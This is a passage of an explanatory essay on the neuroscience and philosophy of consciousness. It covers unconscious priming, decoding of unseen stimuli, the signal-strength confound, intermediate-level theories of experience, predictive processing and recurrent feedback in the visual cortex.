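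The visible second pair faded in over two seconds, so a brief unconscious effect might have ended before people could respond. The researchers therefore also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, including a response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and usually differs between related and unrelated things. They found no convincing difference for hidden pairs, even with 45 people.

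### Could opposite effects cancel out?

A hidden stimulus can affect every participant's behaviour without changing the group average, if it speeds up half of them and slows down the rest. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, tested whether this had happened in 26 null results from eight studies, with 470 participants in all.

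One of the five tests from Yaron's team randomly splits each person's trials into two halves and checks whether the effect goes in the same direction in both. It repeats this 500 times to measure how consistent the person is. The team simulated 15 people who all responded to a hidden stimulus, some by speeding up and others by slowing down. An ordinary test of the average found no effect, but the halves agreed 92 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in a simulation with no effects.

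In the real data, three of the five tests found no hidden effects. The other two found two each, including one in common, for a total of three different effects. By chance, each test should produce one or two false positives among 26 results. To check that these two tests could find hidden effects, the team applied them to 136 null results from other areas of psychology, mostly about how confident people felt in their answers. One test found hidden effects in 62 per cent of these results and the other in 69 per cent.

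The comparison is less decisive than it looks because studies of hidden stimuli often have too few people and trials to reveal small effects. The team's simulations confirmed that their tests would miss many of these effects. They calculated, however, that if even one in eight of the data sets contained a real effect, one of the tests should have found more than it did. Their work mainly removes one explanation for the null results. Because they selected only results that were null, it has no bearing on effects that do show up in the average, such as the faster responses after hidden numbers.

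### Remembering and stopping

Studies of memory give more support to the idea that unreported information travels far through the brain. In 2011, David Soto and colleagues reported that people could compare the tilt of a masked pattern with that of a visible pattern shown seconds later, even when they said they had not seen the masked one. Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues later found that, after a delay of several seconds, people could report the locations of targets they said they had not seen with better than chance accuracy.

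Good guesses after a delay, like immediate ones, could come from faint experiences that people did not report. But Trübutschek's team also recorded magnetic signals from the brain. When people had seen the target, a characteristic change in rhythm continued over the frontal cortex during the delay, and the team could work out the target's location from the recordings. Both signs disappeared when people had not seen the target, although they could still find its location afterwards. The team suggested that temporary changes in the connections between neurons had stored the location without continuous activity. If so, information can remain in the brain without showing up in recordings.

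This kind of memory may also be less flexible than ordinary memory. The brain-scan experiment *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* found that the brain could distinguish unseen information that mattered for the task from unseen information that did not. It found no evidence that the brain prioritized the relevant information.

In 2008, Simon van Gaal and colleagues made the most direct claim that unreported information reaches the prefrontal cortex. People had to press a button quickly but hold back if a particular sign appeared first. When a mask hid the sign, they usually pressed anyway, but more slowly, and occasionally they held back. The hidden sign produced activity over the back of the head and then, slightly later, over the front. The stronger a person's frontal activity, the more the hidden sign affected their behaviour.

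Electrodes on the scalp locate activity only roughly, though the same group later reported similar results with brain scans. The frontal activity is also hard to interpret. People had seen the stop sign clearly on other trials and had practised obeying it, so they could have prepared to stop at anything with that shape, much as Kunde suggested that people prepare responses to the numbers they expect. In that case, the frontal activity would show that stopping had begun, but might not include any information about which sign had appeared.

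### Decoding pictures that people did not see

Researchers use decoding to find out whether a brain area contains information about a stimulus. They train a program on recordings of brain activity, then test whether it can use new recordings to identify what the person was shown. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, the program detects patterns across many small volumes of brain tissue. Two categories of stimulus can produce different patterns even if the area is equally active overall for both.

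Mei, Santana and Soto (2022), in *Informative neural representations of unseen contents during higher-order processing in human brains*, used this method on seven people, each of whom completed 1,728 trials over six days. On each trial, a picture of something animate or inanimate appeared briefly between bursts of visual noise. People guessed which it was and then rated their experience. On trials rated "no experience", a program could still decode the category from the fusiform region, the parietal lobe and the prefrontal cortex in most of the seven people. A program trained on pictures they had seen clearly also worked for the unseen ones, so seen and unseen pictures must have produced partly similar patterns.

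Some of these people may have seen more than they reported, since three of the seven guessed the category of "unseen" pictures better than chance. Their accuracy matters especially for the prefrontal result, because that area may hold the person's guess. If someone guesses correctly on 60 per cent of trials, a program that can read only the guess from brain activity will also get the category right on 60 per cent of trials. That result could be mistaken for evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents the picture.

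The other four people guessed no better than chance, so a program could have learned little from their guesses. Mei and Soto (2025), in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*, reanalysed the same data by training a program on one person and testing it on another. With all seven people, they could decode the category of unseen pictures from visual, parietal and prefrontal areas. With only the four who guessed at chance, they could still decode it from visual and parietal areas but not from the prefrontal cortex. One would expect this if the program had been reading guesses from the prefrontal cortex. But four people make only 12 training-test pairings, compared with 42 for seven, so a small effect would also have been easier to miss.

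A second method did give a positive prefrontal result for these four people. Mei and Soto used an artificial neural network trained to recognise images to predict which pictures should produce similar brain activity. The predictions correlated with the actual responses to unseen pictures in frontal and parietal areas as well as visual ones, but the correlations were tiny, and the scale on their maps ended at 0.04. Mei and Soto also treated the results of the pairings as independent, even though each person appeared in many of them, which probably made the findings look more certain than they were.

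*No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* adds support from different data. It reports decoding unseen stimuli from higher visual cortex on the left, the tip of the temporal lobe and the lateral frontal cortex. Accuracy was again low. The threshold for significance was 50.8 per cent, and even stimuli that people had seen reached only about 55 per cent. Decoding succeeded in no other areas, including early visual areas. Yet information about a picture can hardly reach the frontal cortex of a healthy person without first passing through early visual areas. The method must have missed it there, and it could equally miss information in the frontal cortex in other experiments.

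Recordings of electrical and magnetic activity show when information arrives. In one experiment, people reported where a brief target had appeared and whether they had seen it. When they gave the right location but denied seeing the target, a good deal of information about its location still spread across the cortex. From about 270 milliseconds after the target appeared, the upper parietal and frontal areas also contained information present only when people had seen it. These areas may therefore respond differently to seen and unseen targets even if some information about both reaches them.

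### Is the signal unconscious or just weak?

How far a stimulus seems to travel also depends on how experimenters make it invisible. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, compared two ways of hiding pictures of faces and houses from 43 people. In one condition, the experimenters kept adjusting the contrast of the masks so that people reported seeing about half the pictures. When people reported seeing nothing, they could still tell faces from houses quite well, with a d' of 1.20. In the other, the masks had full contrast and d' was 0.02.

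Like visible pictures, the pictures that people only said they hadn't seen left more information about their category in the higher visual areas than in V1. For the pictures that people could not tell apart, the amount hardly changed from one area to the next, and the evidence for any information in the most advanced areas was weak. But the masks averaged 12 per cent contrast for the first set and 100 per cent for the second. Information about the second set may have been lost on the way to the higher areas because the stronger masks had left so little of it at the start. Stein's team looked only at visual cortex, so their results can't show whether information about either set reached the frontal lobes.

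Matthias Michel thinks this problem affects much of the research on what consciousness does. He uses "signal strength" to mean how well a person can discriminate a feature, not how bright or loud the stimulus is. Stimuli that people consciously see usually have stronger signals than those they don't. If only the consciously seen stimuli affect memory or reach the prefrontal cortex, their stronger signals may be the reason. Michel and Hakwan Lau therefore want experimenters to compare conscious and unconscious stimuli that people can discriminate equally well.

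Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, objects that this may remove part of what researchers are trying to study. He argues that it would be absurd to test whether height helps people at basketball by comparing only people whose bones are the same length. Michel and Lau reply that height and bone length always go together, whereas people with blindsight can discriminate stimuli without being conscious of them. But Schwitzgebel points out that people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night, although their bones have not grown. Height can therefore change while bone length stays the same, and holding bone length constant would still be a mistake.

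The same could be true of consciousness if being able to discriminate something is part of being conscious of it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of global workspace theory, in which the processes that share the workspace may include the one that makes discriminations. Experimenters who matched discrimination would then have matched part of consciousness. They could not use the results against workspace theory without first assuming it was false.

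Michel replied in the comments on Schwitzgebel's post that a dissociation is indeed not enough by itself, but argued that the gap in blindsight is far larger than a centimetre of height. He also offered a weaker version of his claim, that experimenters should at least make sure some useful vision remains in the unconscious condition. Nobody would study unconscious vision by giving people glasses that blurred everything until they were nearly blind, and he thinks strong masks often have much the same effect. Schwitzgebel accepted most of this, but still thought that requiring exactly matched discrimination might go too far.

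The weaker version is enough to cast doubt on many of the failures. In the experiments with pairs of objects, the gap before the mask was 200 milliseconds when people could see the first pair and 17 when they could not. The shorter gap may have prevented people from recognising either object, leaving no relation to process, consciously or otherwise. Researchers could instead leave the stimulus intact and distract the viewer. The COGITATE Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes an experiment in which clear pictures appear for relatively long periods behind an absorbing video game, and players sometimes fail to notice them. Distraction may also weaken the brain's response, so researchers would still have to check the signal's strength.

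When a study reports finding information about an unseen stimulus in the prefrontal cortex, the main doubt is whether people really failed to see the stimulus. A weak signal can't explain the result away, because it would make the finding more striking.

### Decodable information may go unused

Even when a program can use a region's activity to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, the brain may not use the difference. The program has advantages that every part of the brain may lack. Researchers tell it during training what was shown on each trial, and it can compare hundreds of trials and measure tiny differences across the whole region. The neurons that receive signals from that region may be connected to only a few of its cells, or may respond only to their total activity, which could be the same for both kinds of stimulus.

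The difference could also be a side effect. If pictures of animals made people slightly more alert than pictures of vehicles, even without their noticing, a program might use signs of alertness to tell the two apart. The area would then carry information about the category without representing it.

The four people who guessed at chance in Mei and Soto's data had enough information in their visual and parietal areas for a program to do better than chance, yet they could not use it to choose between two buttons. Mei and Soto acknowledge that some accounts of representation require the information to guide behaviour, and suggest that unseen pictures might do so under other conditions. To show that the brain uses the information, researchers would have to interfere with the activity and see whether behaviour changes. The magnetic pulses that disrupted grasping provide this kind of evidence for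 the parietal grasping area, but there is no comparable evidence for the decoded prefrontal patterns.

If the highest level is simply the latest anatomical stage, however, unreported information counts against the proposal just by reaching that stage, even if it isn't used there. Reliably decoding unreported content from the prefrontal cortex would show that it got that far. The evidence is only suggestive, because the effects are small and the best data come from seven people. A defender who replies that the prefrontal cortex carries the information without representing it is now distinguishing reportable from unreportable content by what the brain does with it, rather than by how far it travels.

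## Is conscious content found at the most abstract level?

Someone looking at a coffee mug sees its handle at a particular angle, but can also say that the object is a mug, which is true from any side. If "the highest level" means the brain's most abstract stage, people should be able to report abstractions, and particulars should be the only things they fail to report. The decoding experiments with unseen pictures count somewhat against this, because the difference between animate and inanimate things is fairly abstract. Another problem is that much of what people do report, such as the angle of the handle, is not abstract.

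### An observer at the top

Riddle and Schooler's Nested Observer Windows model is the most direct statement of the view that consciousness sits at the top. An observer window is a part of the brain that combines information into a single representation, within limits of space and time. A neuron can be an observer window, and so can a region of cortex containing many neurons. The windows are nested, like a mosaic in which every tile is itself a mosaic. Each window works partly on its own, and a person's unified consciousness belongs to the largest and slowest window, at the top.

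Three relations between electrical rhythms hold this hierarchy together:

- Synchrony turns many parts into one window. Their rhythms rise and fall together, with no delay.
- Coherence lets windows at the same level exchange information. Their rhythms keep a steady delay, for example when activity in one region always peaks 20 milliseconds after activity in another.
- Cross-frequency coupling connects different levels. The strength of a fast rhythm in a small window depends on the timing of a slow rhythm in the larger window around it.

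Researchers can measure cross-frequency coupling like this:

coupling = | Σ M × e^(iθ) | / N

Here θ is the position in the slow cycle at one moment, M is the strength of the fast rhythm at that moment, and N is the number of measurements. Each measurement can be drawn as an arrow with direction θ and length M. Suppose four measurements are evenly spaced around the slow cycle. If the fast rhythm always has strength 1, the four arrows cancel out and the coupling is 0. If its strength is 3 at the peak of the slow cycle and 1 elsewhere, the arrows add up to a length of 2, which divided by the four measurements gives a coupling of 0.5.

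In this model, information becomes more abstract as it passes from fast rhythms to slow ones. For example, in the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, fast neural activity encodes particular places, while a slower rhythm encodes a path through them. A path is a sequence of places, so the slower rhythm represents a different kind of thing.

Commands pass down the same hierarchy and gain detail on the way. A pianist decides to play a phrase, and lower windows, trained by thousands of hours of practice, turn that rough command into muscle contractions. The pianist is not aware of the separate muscles and does not need to be. This fits the three-claim proposal well, since the details shape behaviour without being represented at the apex. The apex also has only limited influence over the windows below it, which would explain why an optical illusion persists after people learn that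 it is an illusion.

Riddle and Schooler leave open whether only the apex is conscious, or every window above some threshold of complexity, or every window. On the last two views, the information that moves the pianist's fingers might be part of an experience other than the pianist's own. Riddle and Schooler suggest looking for separate streams of consciousness by giving one demanding task to a hypnotised person and another to the "hidden observer" that some hypnotised people seem to have. If the tasks interfered with each other less than usual, that would favour separate streams, but the brain might instead have divided the work between two processes, only one of them conscious.

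### How much of the model has evidence behind it?

Brain-stimulation experiments from before 2024 support parts of the mechanism. In one, researchers applied weak alternating currents over the prefrontal cortex, and people's working memory improved more when the current combined a slow and a fast rhythm than when it contained only one. In others, stimulating frontal and parietal areas in time with each other also improved performance. These experiments make it likely that rhythms help people think, but their results would be just as likely if the brain had no apex.

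Riddle and Schooler accept that their model would work without an apex. It would then resemble Dennett's view that the brain contains many competing accounts of events and no single place where they come together. They include the apex because experience seems to have one point of view. They think it probably completes a cycle about every five seconds and may depend on the outermost layer of the cortex, but they describe the evidence as limited. Slow activity of this kind increases during deep sleep and anaesthesia, which looks like a serious objection. They reply that the apex may stay conscious at such times while receiving almost nothing from the cortex. That would be hard to check, because nobody can give a report at the time.

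The proposal's predictions about the apex are left for future work. One is that disrupting synchrony there should remove conscious experience while leaving the rest of the brain working, as in sleepwalking. Another is that when people's eyes keep moving along the lines of a book while their minds are elsewhere, the windows that process the words should show no cross-frequency coupling with higher ones. The second would be a good test because it specifies what should be missing from the brain when information stays at a lower level.

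Riddle and Schooler describe the apex as rich in detailed images supplied by windows in the visual cortex, so even in this model it does not contain only abstractions. The observer may therefore be at the top even though most of what it observes comes from lower levels.

### Surfaces seen from one side

The linguist Ray Jackendoff thought that conscious experience corresponds to intermediate levels of processing. In *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), he argued against theories that identify consciousness with a central processor, the part of a computer that assigns tasks and controls the rest.

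For vision, Jackendoff relied on the neuroscientist David Marr, who divided seeing into stages. An early stage finds edges, the places where brightness changes sharply. Suppose the brightness along a line is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The steps between neighbouring values are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the changes in those steps are 10, 10, −10, −10. The changes switch from positive to negative at the steepest step, between 20 and 40, which marks the edge. Marr called such a switch a zero-crossing.

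The next stage builds what Marr called the 2½-D sketch, which represents the distance and slant of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. The last stage builds a three-dimensional model of the object that does not depend on the viewpoint. When a mug turns so that its handle points away from you, the sketch changes but the model stays the same.

Experience seems to match the sketch. Nobody sees zero-crossings, and a turning mug looks different from one moment to the next. Crick and Koch (2002), in *The problem of consciousness*, illustrate this with a person whose back is turned. You see the back of the head, but you would be very surprised if the person turned round and had no face, so your brain has also inferred that there is one. They suggest that this inference comes from a three-dimensional model, and that when you imagine the face, the model produces a new view of a surface.

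The example shows that the face is not part of what you see, but you can still report it, since you will say yes if someone asks whether the person has a face. In Block's terms, you have access to the face without a visual experience of it. Marchi and Romano (2014), in *Syntactic Structures and the Conscious Awareness of Language Experience*, point out that Jackendoff separated experience from reasoning and understanding, and that his theory is about experience. If he is right, Riddle and Schooler have probably misjudged which level experience resembles. But the proposal is about report, so an abstract model that people can easily put into words doesn't count against it.

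Jackendoff's account of language comes closer to the proposal. The sounds "b" and "p" differ mainly in how soon the voice starts after the lips open, but listeners hear one consonant or the other, not the delay. At the abstract end, Jackendoff thinks people do not experience thoughts themselves, only the words and images that express them. "The form of the thought itself is not conscious, not available to introspection," he said in Tufts Now's *Exploring the Thought Bubble* (2012). In his talk *Language, Meaning, and Rational Thought*, he gave two reasons for separating thought from inner speech: people can express the same thought in different languages, and babies and apes think without any language. These are good reasons to think that thoughts are not made of words, but they do not settle whether people can experience a thought in some other way.

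### What brain damage suggests

The philosopher Jesse Prinz updated Jackendoff's theory using evidence from the brain. He places Marr's early stage roughly in V1, the last stage in the inferotemporal cortex, where recognition takes place, and the intermediate one in the areas between them. Marchi and Romano describe the evidence he draws from damage at each level:

| Damage | What happens | How Prinz's theory explains it |
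|---|---|---|
| V1 | People lose visual experience, but some still have visual images or hallucinations | Higher areas can still activate the intermediate ones |
| Intermediate areas | Experience becomes abnormal or disappears | Experience depends on these areas |
| Recognition areas | People can draw an object accurately but cannot say what it is | Intermediate areas still produce the experience |

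The hallucinations matter most for V1. Blindness after V1 damage is weak evidence on its own that visual experience depends on V1, because the damage also cuts off most of the input to every later visual area. People who still hallucinate after such damage evidently don't need a working V1 to have visual experiences.

Patients who can draw objects they cannot recognise are good evidence that people can experience shapes without high-level recognition. However, healthy people may experience more than these patients do. A pipe may look different to someone who recognises it, and an accurate drawing would not reveal that difference.

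Recordings from monkeys can also support either side. Prinz argues that cells in the recognition areas barely respond to changes in viewpoint, although such changes transform what an animal sees. But when researchers show a different picture to each eye, a monkey sees first one and then the other, and Crick and Koch report that activity in many higher areas follows the picture the monkey currently sees. Only some neurons do so in an area that responds to motion. This need not mean that experience arises in the higher areas, because any area that receives information about the picture currently seen would follow it too.

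Intermediate representations cannot be enough for experience, since hidden stimuli must pass through the same areas to be recognized. Prinz argues that these representations become conscious only when attention makes them available to working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it.

In *The Conscious Brain*, a review of Prinz's book, Mole (2013) finds two claims in this theory. The modest claim is that consciousness is availability to working memory, and that in humans only intermediate representations happen to be available to it. The ambitious claim is that being intermediate is part of what makes a representation conscious. Against the ambitious claim, Mole cites a young man with schizophrenia who said he saw things flat, in hundreds of pieces, and had to work out how far away they were. His experience seems too fragmentary for the intermediate level,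 although each piece might still have been a surface.

But Prinz sometimes needs the ambitious claim that a representation must be intermediate to be conscious. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that GY, the patient with blindsight, could apparently pay attention to things he did not consciously see. Prinz replied that GY's brain might not form intermediate representations of them, which explains the lack of experience only if the ambitious claim is true. Prinz also had to explain David Soto's finding that people could use the tilt of an unseen pattern several seconds later. He suggested that a more fragile kind of visual memory had stored the tilt. If so, the dispute depends on which short-term stores count as working memory, and counting only those that hold reportable information would be circular.

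### A planner nobody is aware of

If experience stops at the intermediate level, something above it may be making decisions unconsciously. Crick and Koch (2000) explored this idea in *The Unconscious Homunculus*, drawing on Jackendoff. A homunculus is a little man inside the head who watches what the senses deliver. Philosophers usually reject the homunculus because he would need another little man inside his own head. Crick and Koch (2003) thought a version of it could avoid this problem. They imagined the front of the brain "looking at" the sensory areas at the back. People would be conscious of what the sensory areas represent, including images of their own thoughts, but perhaps not of most of the activity at the front. They added that researchers had reached no consensus about this.

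In *Interview with Christof Koch*, Koch told Ramsøy that the homunculus consists of the brain areas involved in high-level thinking and decisions that a person has no conscious access to. As evidence of such decisions, he cited Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which electrical activity in the brain began to build up hundreds of milliseconds before people felt they wanted to move. Koch took this to mean that the brain had already decided. But the activity might only show that a movement was becoming more likely, with the decision still to come.

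Taylor (2003) took the opposite view in a reply to Crick and Koch, and called consciousness the brain's "highest level control system". The proposal about levels depends on something like Taylor's view. If Crick and Koch are right, people cannot report their most abstract plans, and the words and images they can report come from lower levels.

### Expectations that shape what people see

A framework called predictive processing explains how unconscious information at a high level could affect perception. It treats the brain as a hierarchy that constantly guesses the causes of its input:

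1. Each level sends a prediction down to the level below about what should be happening there.
2. The lower level compares the prediction with the activity it has, and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up.
3. The higher level changes its guess to reduce the error, and sends down a new prediction.
4. The brain gives each error a weight according to its precision, meaning how reliable the signal seems to be.

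Suppose you expect a friend to be standing 10 metres away, while the signal from your eyes suggests 14. The prediction error is 4 metres, and the new estimate is:

estimate = 10 + 4 × (precision of signal) / (precision of signal + precision of prediction)

In bright sunshine, the signal might be three times as precise as the prediction, so the estimate moves to 13 metres. In fog, the signal might be a third as precise as the prediction, so the estimate moves to 11 metres.

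A prediction can also be very general. A grey disc on paper, light at the top and dark at the bottom, could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common, and the brain treats light from above as four times as likely as light from below, then a bump is four times as likely as a dent. Most people see a bump, and if they turn the page upside down, they see a dent. They do not see the assumption about light, and knowing that the disc is flat ink does not make the bump go away.

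Helmholtz would have called this an unconscious inference whose major premise is the rule about light. Crick and Koch point out that the two-dimensional images in the eyes fit many different scenes, so the brain has to choose one using past experience, either its own or that of distant ancestors.

### Why experience might fall in the middle

Predictive processing does not by itself explain which predictions people experience. In *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, Hohwy and Seth (2020) say that the framework is not a theory of consciousness, but recommend it as a foundation for one. In *Expecting some Action*, Nave, Deane and colleagues (2022) note that the framework's mathematics also describes shivering, which requires no awareness.

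Francesco Marchi and Jakob Hohwy suggested in 2020 that the level of conscious content depends on action. As Nave and colleagues explain their view, the brain selects actions by comparing policies, or possible courses of action, and needs predictions at a level of detail that helps it choose. Tiny changes in the light from a mug make no difference to how you should pick it up, and wanting to write a book is too general a goal to determine your next hand movement. But you can use a surface's size, distance and angle to work out where to reach. On this view, people are conscious of the world at the scale of their own basic actions, and an animal that moved on a different scale would experience a different level.

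This gives Jackendoff's intermediate level a purpose, which his original argument from introspection did not. However, Nave and colleagues doubt that the scale of human action is the whole explanation. People watching a ball game can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, who is large, slow and easy to act on. Playing action video games can make people more sensitive to faint contrasts. The level of detail in experience therefore changes with interests and training. Nave and colleagues propose that it depends on what a person wants to control as well as what they can. For example, when lunchtime approaches, the fridge and the soup inside it stand out more than they did an hour before.

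D.F., the patient who could post a card through a slot she could not describe, is a harder case. She guided her hand using information at exactly the scale needed for action, yet she did not seem to experience it. Nave and colleagues reply that experience presents a choice of actions, and that once the person has chosen, the brain can guide the action without experience. In a 1996 experiment, D.F. often gripped unfamiliar grey objects in ways unsuited to using them. She could fit her grip to an object but could not see what it allowed her to do. The distinction between choosing an action and guiding it is reasonable, but the experiment is weak support for it, because D.F. could not recognise shapes and would have chosen poor grips whatever experience is for.

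### Does the gist come first?

In Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar's 2002 reverse hierarchy theory, signals first travel up the visual hierarchy without awareness. Conscious vision then begins at the top, with the general picture that the high levels have formed, such as "a street with people in it", and adds details as attention moves back down. Crick and Koch included a similar sequence in their framework, although they thought the planning areas might be unconscious. They distinguished high levels of the visual hierarchy from high levels of the whole brain.

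The theory fits the common experience of recognising a kind of scene at a glance without being able to say what was in it. It also fits David Navon's 1977 finding that people usually identify a large letter made of many small ones before they identify the small ones. But a large letter is no more abstract than a small one, and its position and apparent size still depend on where the viewer sits. People may first perceive a blurred version of Marr's surfaces rather than form a description free of any viewpoint, which Jackendoff's theory could accommodate.

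Reverse hierarchy theory helps the proposal in one way and complicates it in another. It explains why fine detail can affect people before they can report it, since the detail is present in early areas from the start. But people who look more closely can report the detail. Either the highest level then represents it, and so is not purely abstract, or reports can draw directly on lower levels. Whether feedback signals produce the experience is a separate question.

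### Do people experience their thoughts?

Many philosophers think Jackendoff was wrong about meaning. Galen Strawson imagined two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands the language. The same sounds reach them both, but their experiences seem very different. A sentence such as "Visiting relatives can be boring" also seems to change when you notice its other meaning, although its sounds stay the same.

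Jackendoff can explain some of this without giving up his theory. Someone who knows French hears separate words where the other listener hears a stream of noise, so the sounds they experience differ. The ambiguous sentence is harder to explain, because its words are the same both times. He could say that each meaning brings different images, or a feeling of having understood. But his main evidence is introspection, and people who introspect disagree about whether their experience includes anything beyond such images and feelings.

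*Ray Jackendoff's phenomenology of language as a refutation of the 'appendage' theory* (1996) uses Jackendoff's own account against him. He holds that language helps people think by giving them something to attend to, such as a step in an argument. If they attend to things they are conscious of, then a conscious process contributes to abstract thinking, and consciousness is more than a by-product of it. This is a good objection to the idea that abstract thinking is done entirely unconsciously, but it leaves open whether people experience the thoughts themselves or only the words that help them think.

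People can usually report what they mean. If they mention a bank, they can say whether they meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Meanings are therefore poor examples of unreported information, even if Jackendoff is right that people don't experience them.

### Influence from above

Information threatens the proposal if it is abstract, affects what people do or see, and cannot be reported. The assumption that light usually comes from above is a good candidate. Most people would agree with it, but they cannot tell that it determined whether they saw a bump or a dent. Other candidates are the five-year-old's knowledge of nouns and verbs and Koch's unconscious decisions, if they exist.

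A defender of the proposal can question whether such information is at a high level. An assumption can be general in content and still be built into the connections of an early visual area. Crick and Koch think some acquired knowledge is embedded in the brain's machinery in this way. Such knowledge might work like the rules Cummins described, which a system follows although no state represents them. In that case it would be at neither a higher nor a lower level than what people see.

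But predictive processing allows for expectations that the brain does represent at high levels and revises in response to prediction errors. If any of those shape what people see without being reportable, they act from a level above conscious content.
In that case, people couldn't be failing to report them because the information never reached the most abstract level, since it was already there. The proposal would need to define the highest level differently, for example by how many other processes can use the information.

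## Does feedback decide what is experienced or reported?

Hidden numbers can prepare a hand movement, and some expectations that people cannot report may come from the brain's most abstract levels. How far information travels and how abstract it becomes therefore don't reliably indicate whether people can report it. The direction of the signals may matter more. According to recurrent processing theory, signals that only move up the hierarchy never produce an experience, whichever area they reach. An experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the areas influence each other. Victor Lamme argues that this exchange within the visual cortex is enough for a visual experience, even if the person cannot report it (*Towards a true neural stance on consciousness*, 2006).

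### From the first sweep to a report

When a new image reaches the eyes, signals pass from each level of the visual cortex to the next, which Lamme calls the feedforward sweep. Each level takes about 10 milliseconds, so within 100 to 150 milliseconds the sweep has crossed the whole brain and motor areas have begun to prepare possible responses. Some neurons respond selectively to colours, shapes or even faces from their first signals. The sweep can therefore extract complex information before the person experiences anything.

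An area may send feedback to the level below within about 10 milliseconds of responding. At first the feedback mostly involves visual areas, and Lamme thinks it lets them combine features such as colour and shape into one organised scene. If it spreads to frontal and parietal areas, the person can also report the scene. In *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025) use Block's terms to summarise Lamme's theory, writing that local feedback produces phenomenal consciousness and global feedback produces access consciousness.

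| Stage | Rough time after the image appears | Result, according to the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward sweep | Up to 100–150 ms | No experience, but possible effects on behaviour |
| Feedback within the visual cortex | From about 100 ms | An experience the person may be unable to report |
| Feedback that includes frontal and parietal areas | Often from about 300 ms | An experience the person can report |

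The times overlap and vary between experiments.

### How a mask could hide a number

The theory gives a simple explanation of masked priming. In the 1998 number experiment, a mask replaced the hidden number after 43 milliseconds. Suppose V1 starts to respond 50 milliseconds after something appears on the screen. It will then respond to a hidden 9 at 50 milliseconds and to the mask at 93. If feedback about the 9 returns a little after 100 milliseconds, V1 will already be responding to the mask, which disrupts the exchange. But the sweep that the 9 started stays 43 milliseconds ahead of the mask's signals all the way to the motor cortex, where it can prepare the hand to press a button.

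Lamme cites recordings that fit this account. Undetectable stimuli still activated V1, higher visual areas, the motor cortex and the frontal eye fields, which help direct gaze. This activity lasted only about as long as the stimulus was on the screen, and masking removed the signals that normally follow.

Interrupted feedback could also explain Vorberg's double dissociation. A longer gap between prime and mask gives the prime's sweep a longer head start, which increases priming. But seeing the prime would depend on whether the mask's signals arrive just as feedback about the prime returns.

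The theory has more difficulty explaining unreported information that lasts. Lamme argues that feedback makes connected neurons active at the same time, which can strengthen their connections, whereas a sweep without feedback has no lasting effect on the brain. Yet in Trübutschek's experiments, temporary changes in the connections between neurons may have stored the locations of targets that people said they had not seen. If feedback caused those changes, the theory implies that people did experience the targets. If it did not, a sweep without feedback can have an effect that lasts for seconds.

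### Squares that monkeys missed

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from monkeys looking at squares made of short lines, on a background of lines with a different orientation. A neuron in V1 responds to only a tiny part of the scene. Experimenters can put exactly the same lines in that part whether they belong to the square or to the background, and the neuron's first response is the same in both cases. But about 100 milliseconds after the scene appears, the neuron becomes more active if the lines belong to the square. This extra activity must depend on other neurons that together cover more of the scene, and some of them are probably in higher areas.

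Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (2002) found in *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* that a mask cuts off the extra activity. That result alone could mean only that masks disturb V1, but Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme (2001) found related evidence without relying on a mask. In *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex*, they reported that monkeys sometimes failed to detect even a conspicuous figure, and that V1 activity after the first 100 milliseconds was weaker when this happened.

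The monkeys reported a square by moving their eyes, and the link between late activity and their responses depended on how readily they reported one. When the experimenters included more trials without a square, the monkeys became more cautious. Late activity then also occurred on trials where they failed to report a square that was there. Lamme suggests that the monkeys saw these squares without reporting them. Someone who thinks experience requires access can instead conclude that late activity is not enough for experience.

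Fahrenfort, Scholte and Lamme (2008), in *The spatiotemporal profile of cortical processing*, found a similar sequence in people by measuring electrical activity from the scalp. Feedforward activity beyond V1 peaked at 121 milliseconds and did not correlate with what people perceived. Feedback activity farther back in the brain peaked at 160 milliseconds and did correlate with perception. Activity then alternated between the back of the brain and frontal and parietal areas, and every stage of this correlated strongly with perception. These results are good evidence that the feedforward sweep is not enough for perception. They can't show that the feedback at 160 milliseconds was enough, because the later frontal activity correlated with perception equally well.

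Feedback signals also make it less useful to define the highest level as the latest stage. V1 is the first area of the cortex to respond to an image, but its activity 160 milliseconds after the image appears can depend on processing that higher areas have already done.

### Interrupting the signals that return

Recordings alone cannot show that people need feedback to see, so researchers have tried to interrupt it. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus appears can stop people from seeing it, although the front of the sweep has already passed V1 by then. Lamme points out that pulses over higher areas prevent seeing at earlier times than pulses over V1. The sweep reaches V1 first, so this timing makes sense if the pulse over V1 disrupts signals returning from higher areas. People may still be able to guess the features of a stimulus that a pulse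 stopped them from seeing, as in blindsight.

Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh tested this more directly in 2001, without showing people anything. They used a magnetic pulse over V5, an area that responds to motion, to make people see a moving flash of light. They also gave a weaker pulse over V1, which could not produce a flash by itself. When the V1 pulse came roughly 10 to 40 milliseconds after the V5 pulse, people often saw no flash, or saw one that did not move. When the V1 pulse came first, they saw the moving flash as usual.

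Because the activity started in V5, V1 did not have to pass any signals up to it. The best explanation is that people normally see the movement only after V5 has sent signals back to V1, and that the weaker pulse disrupted those signals. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from an unusual experience. Feedback to V1 in particular may not be necessary for all vision, since some people still have visual hallucinations after losing V1. The experimenters also relied on what people said they saw, so the pulse might have stopped the movement from reaching the areas needed for report while leaving some experience of it.

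### Conflicts between words and colours

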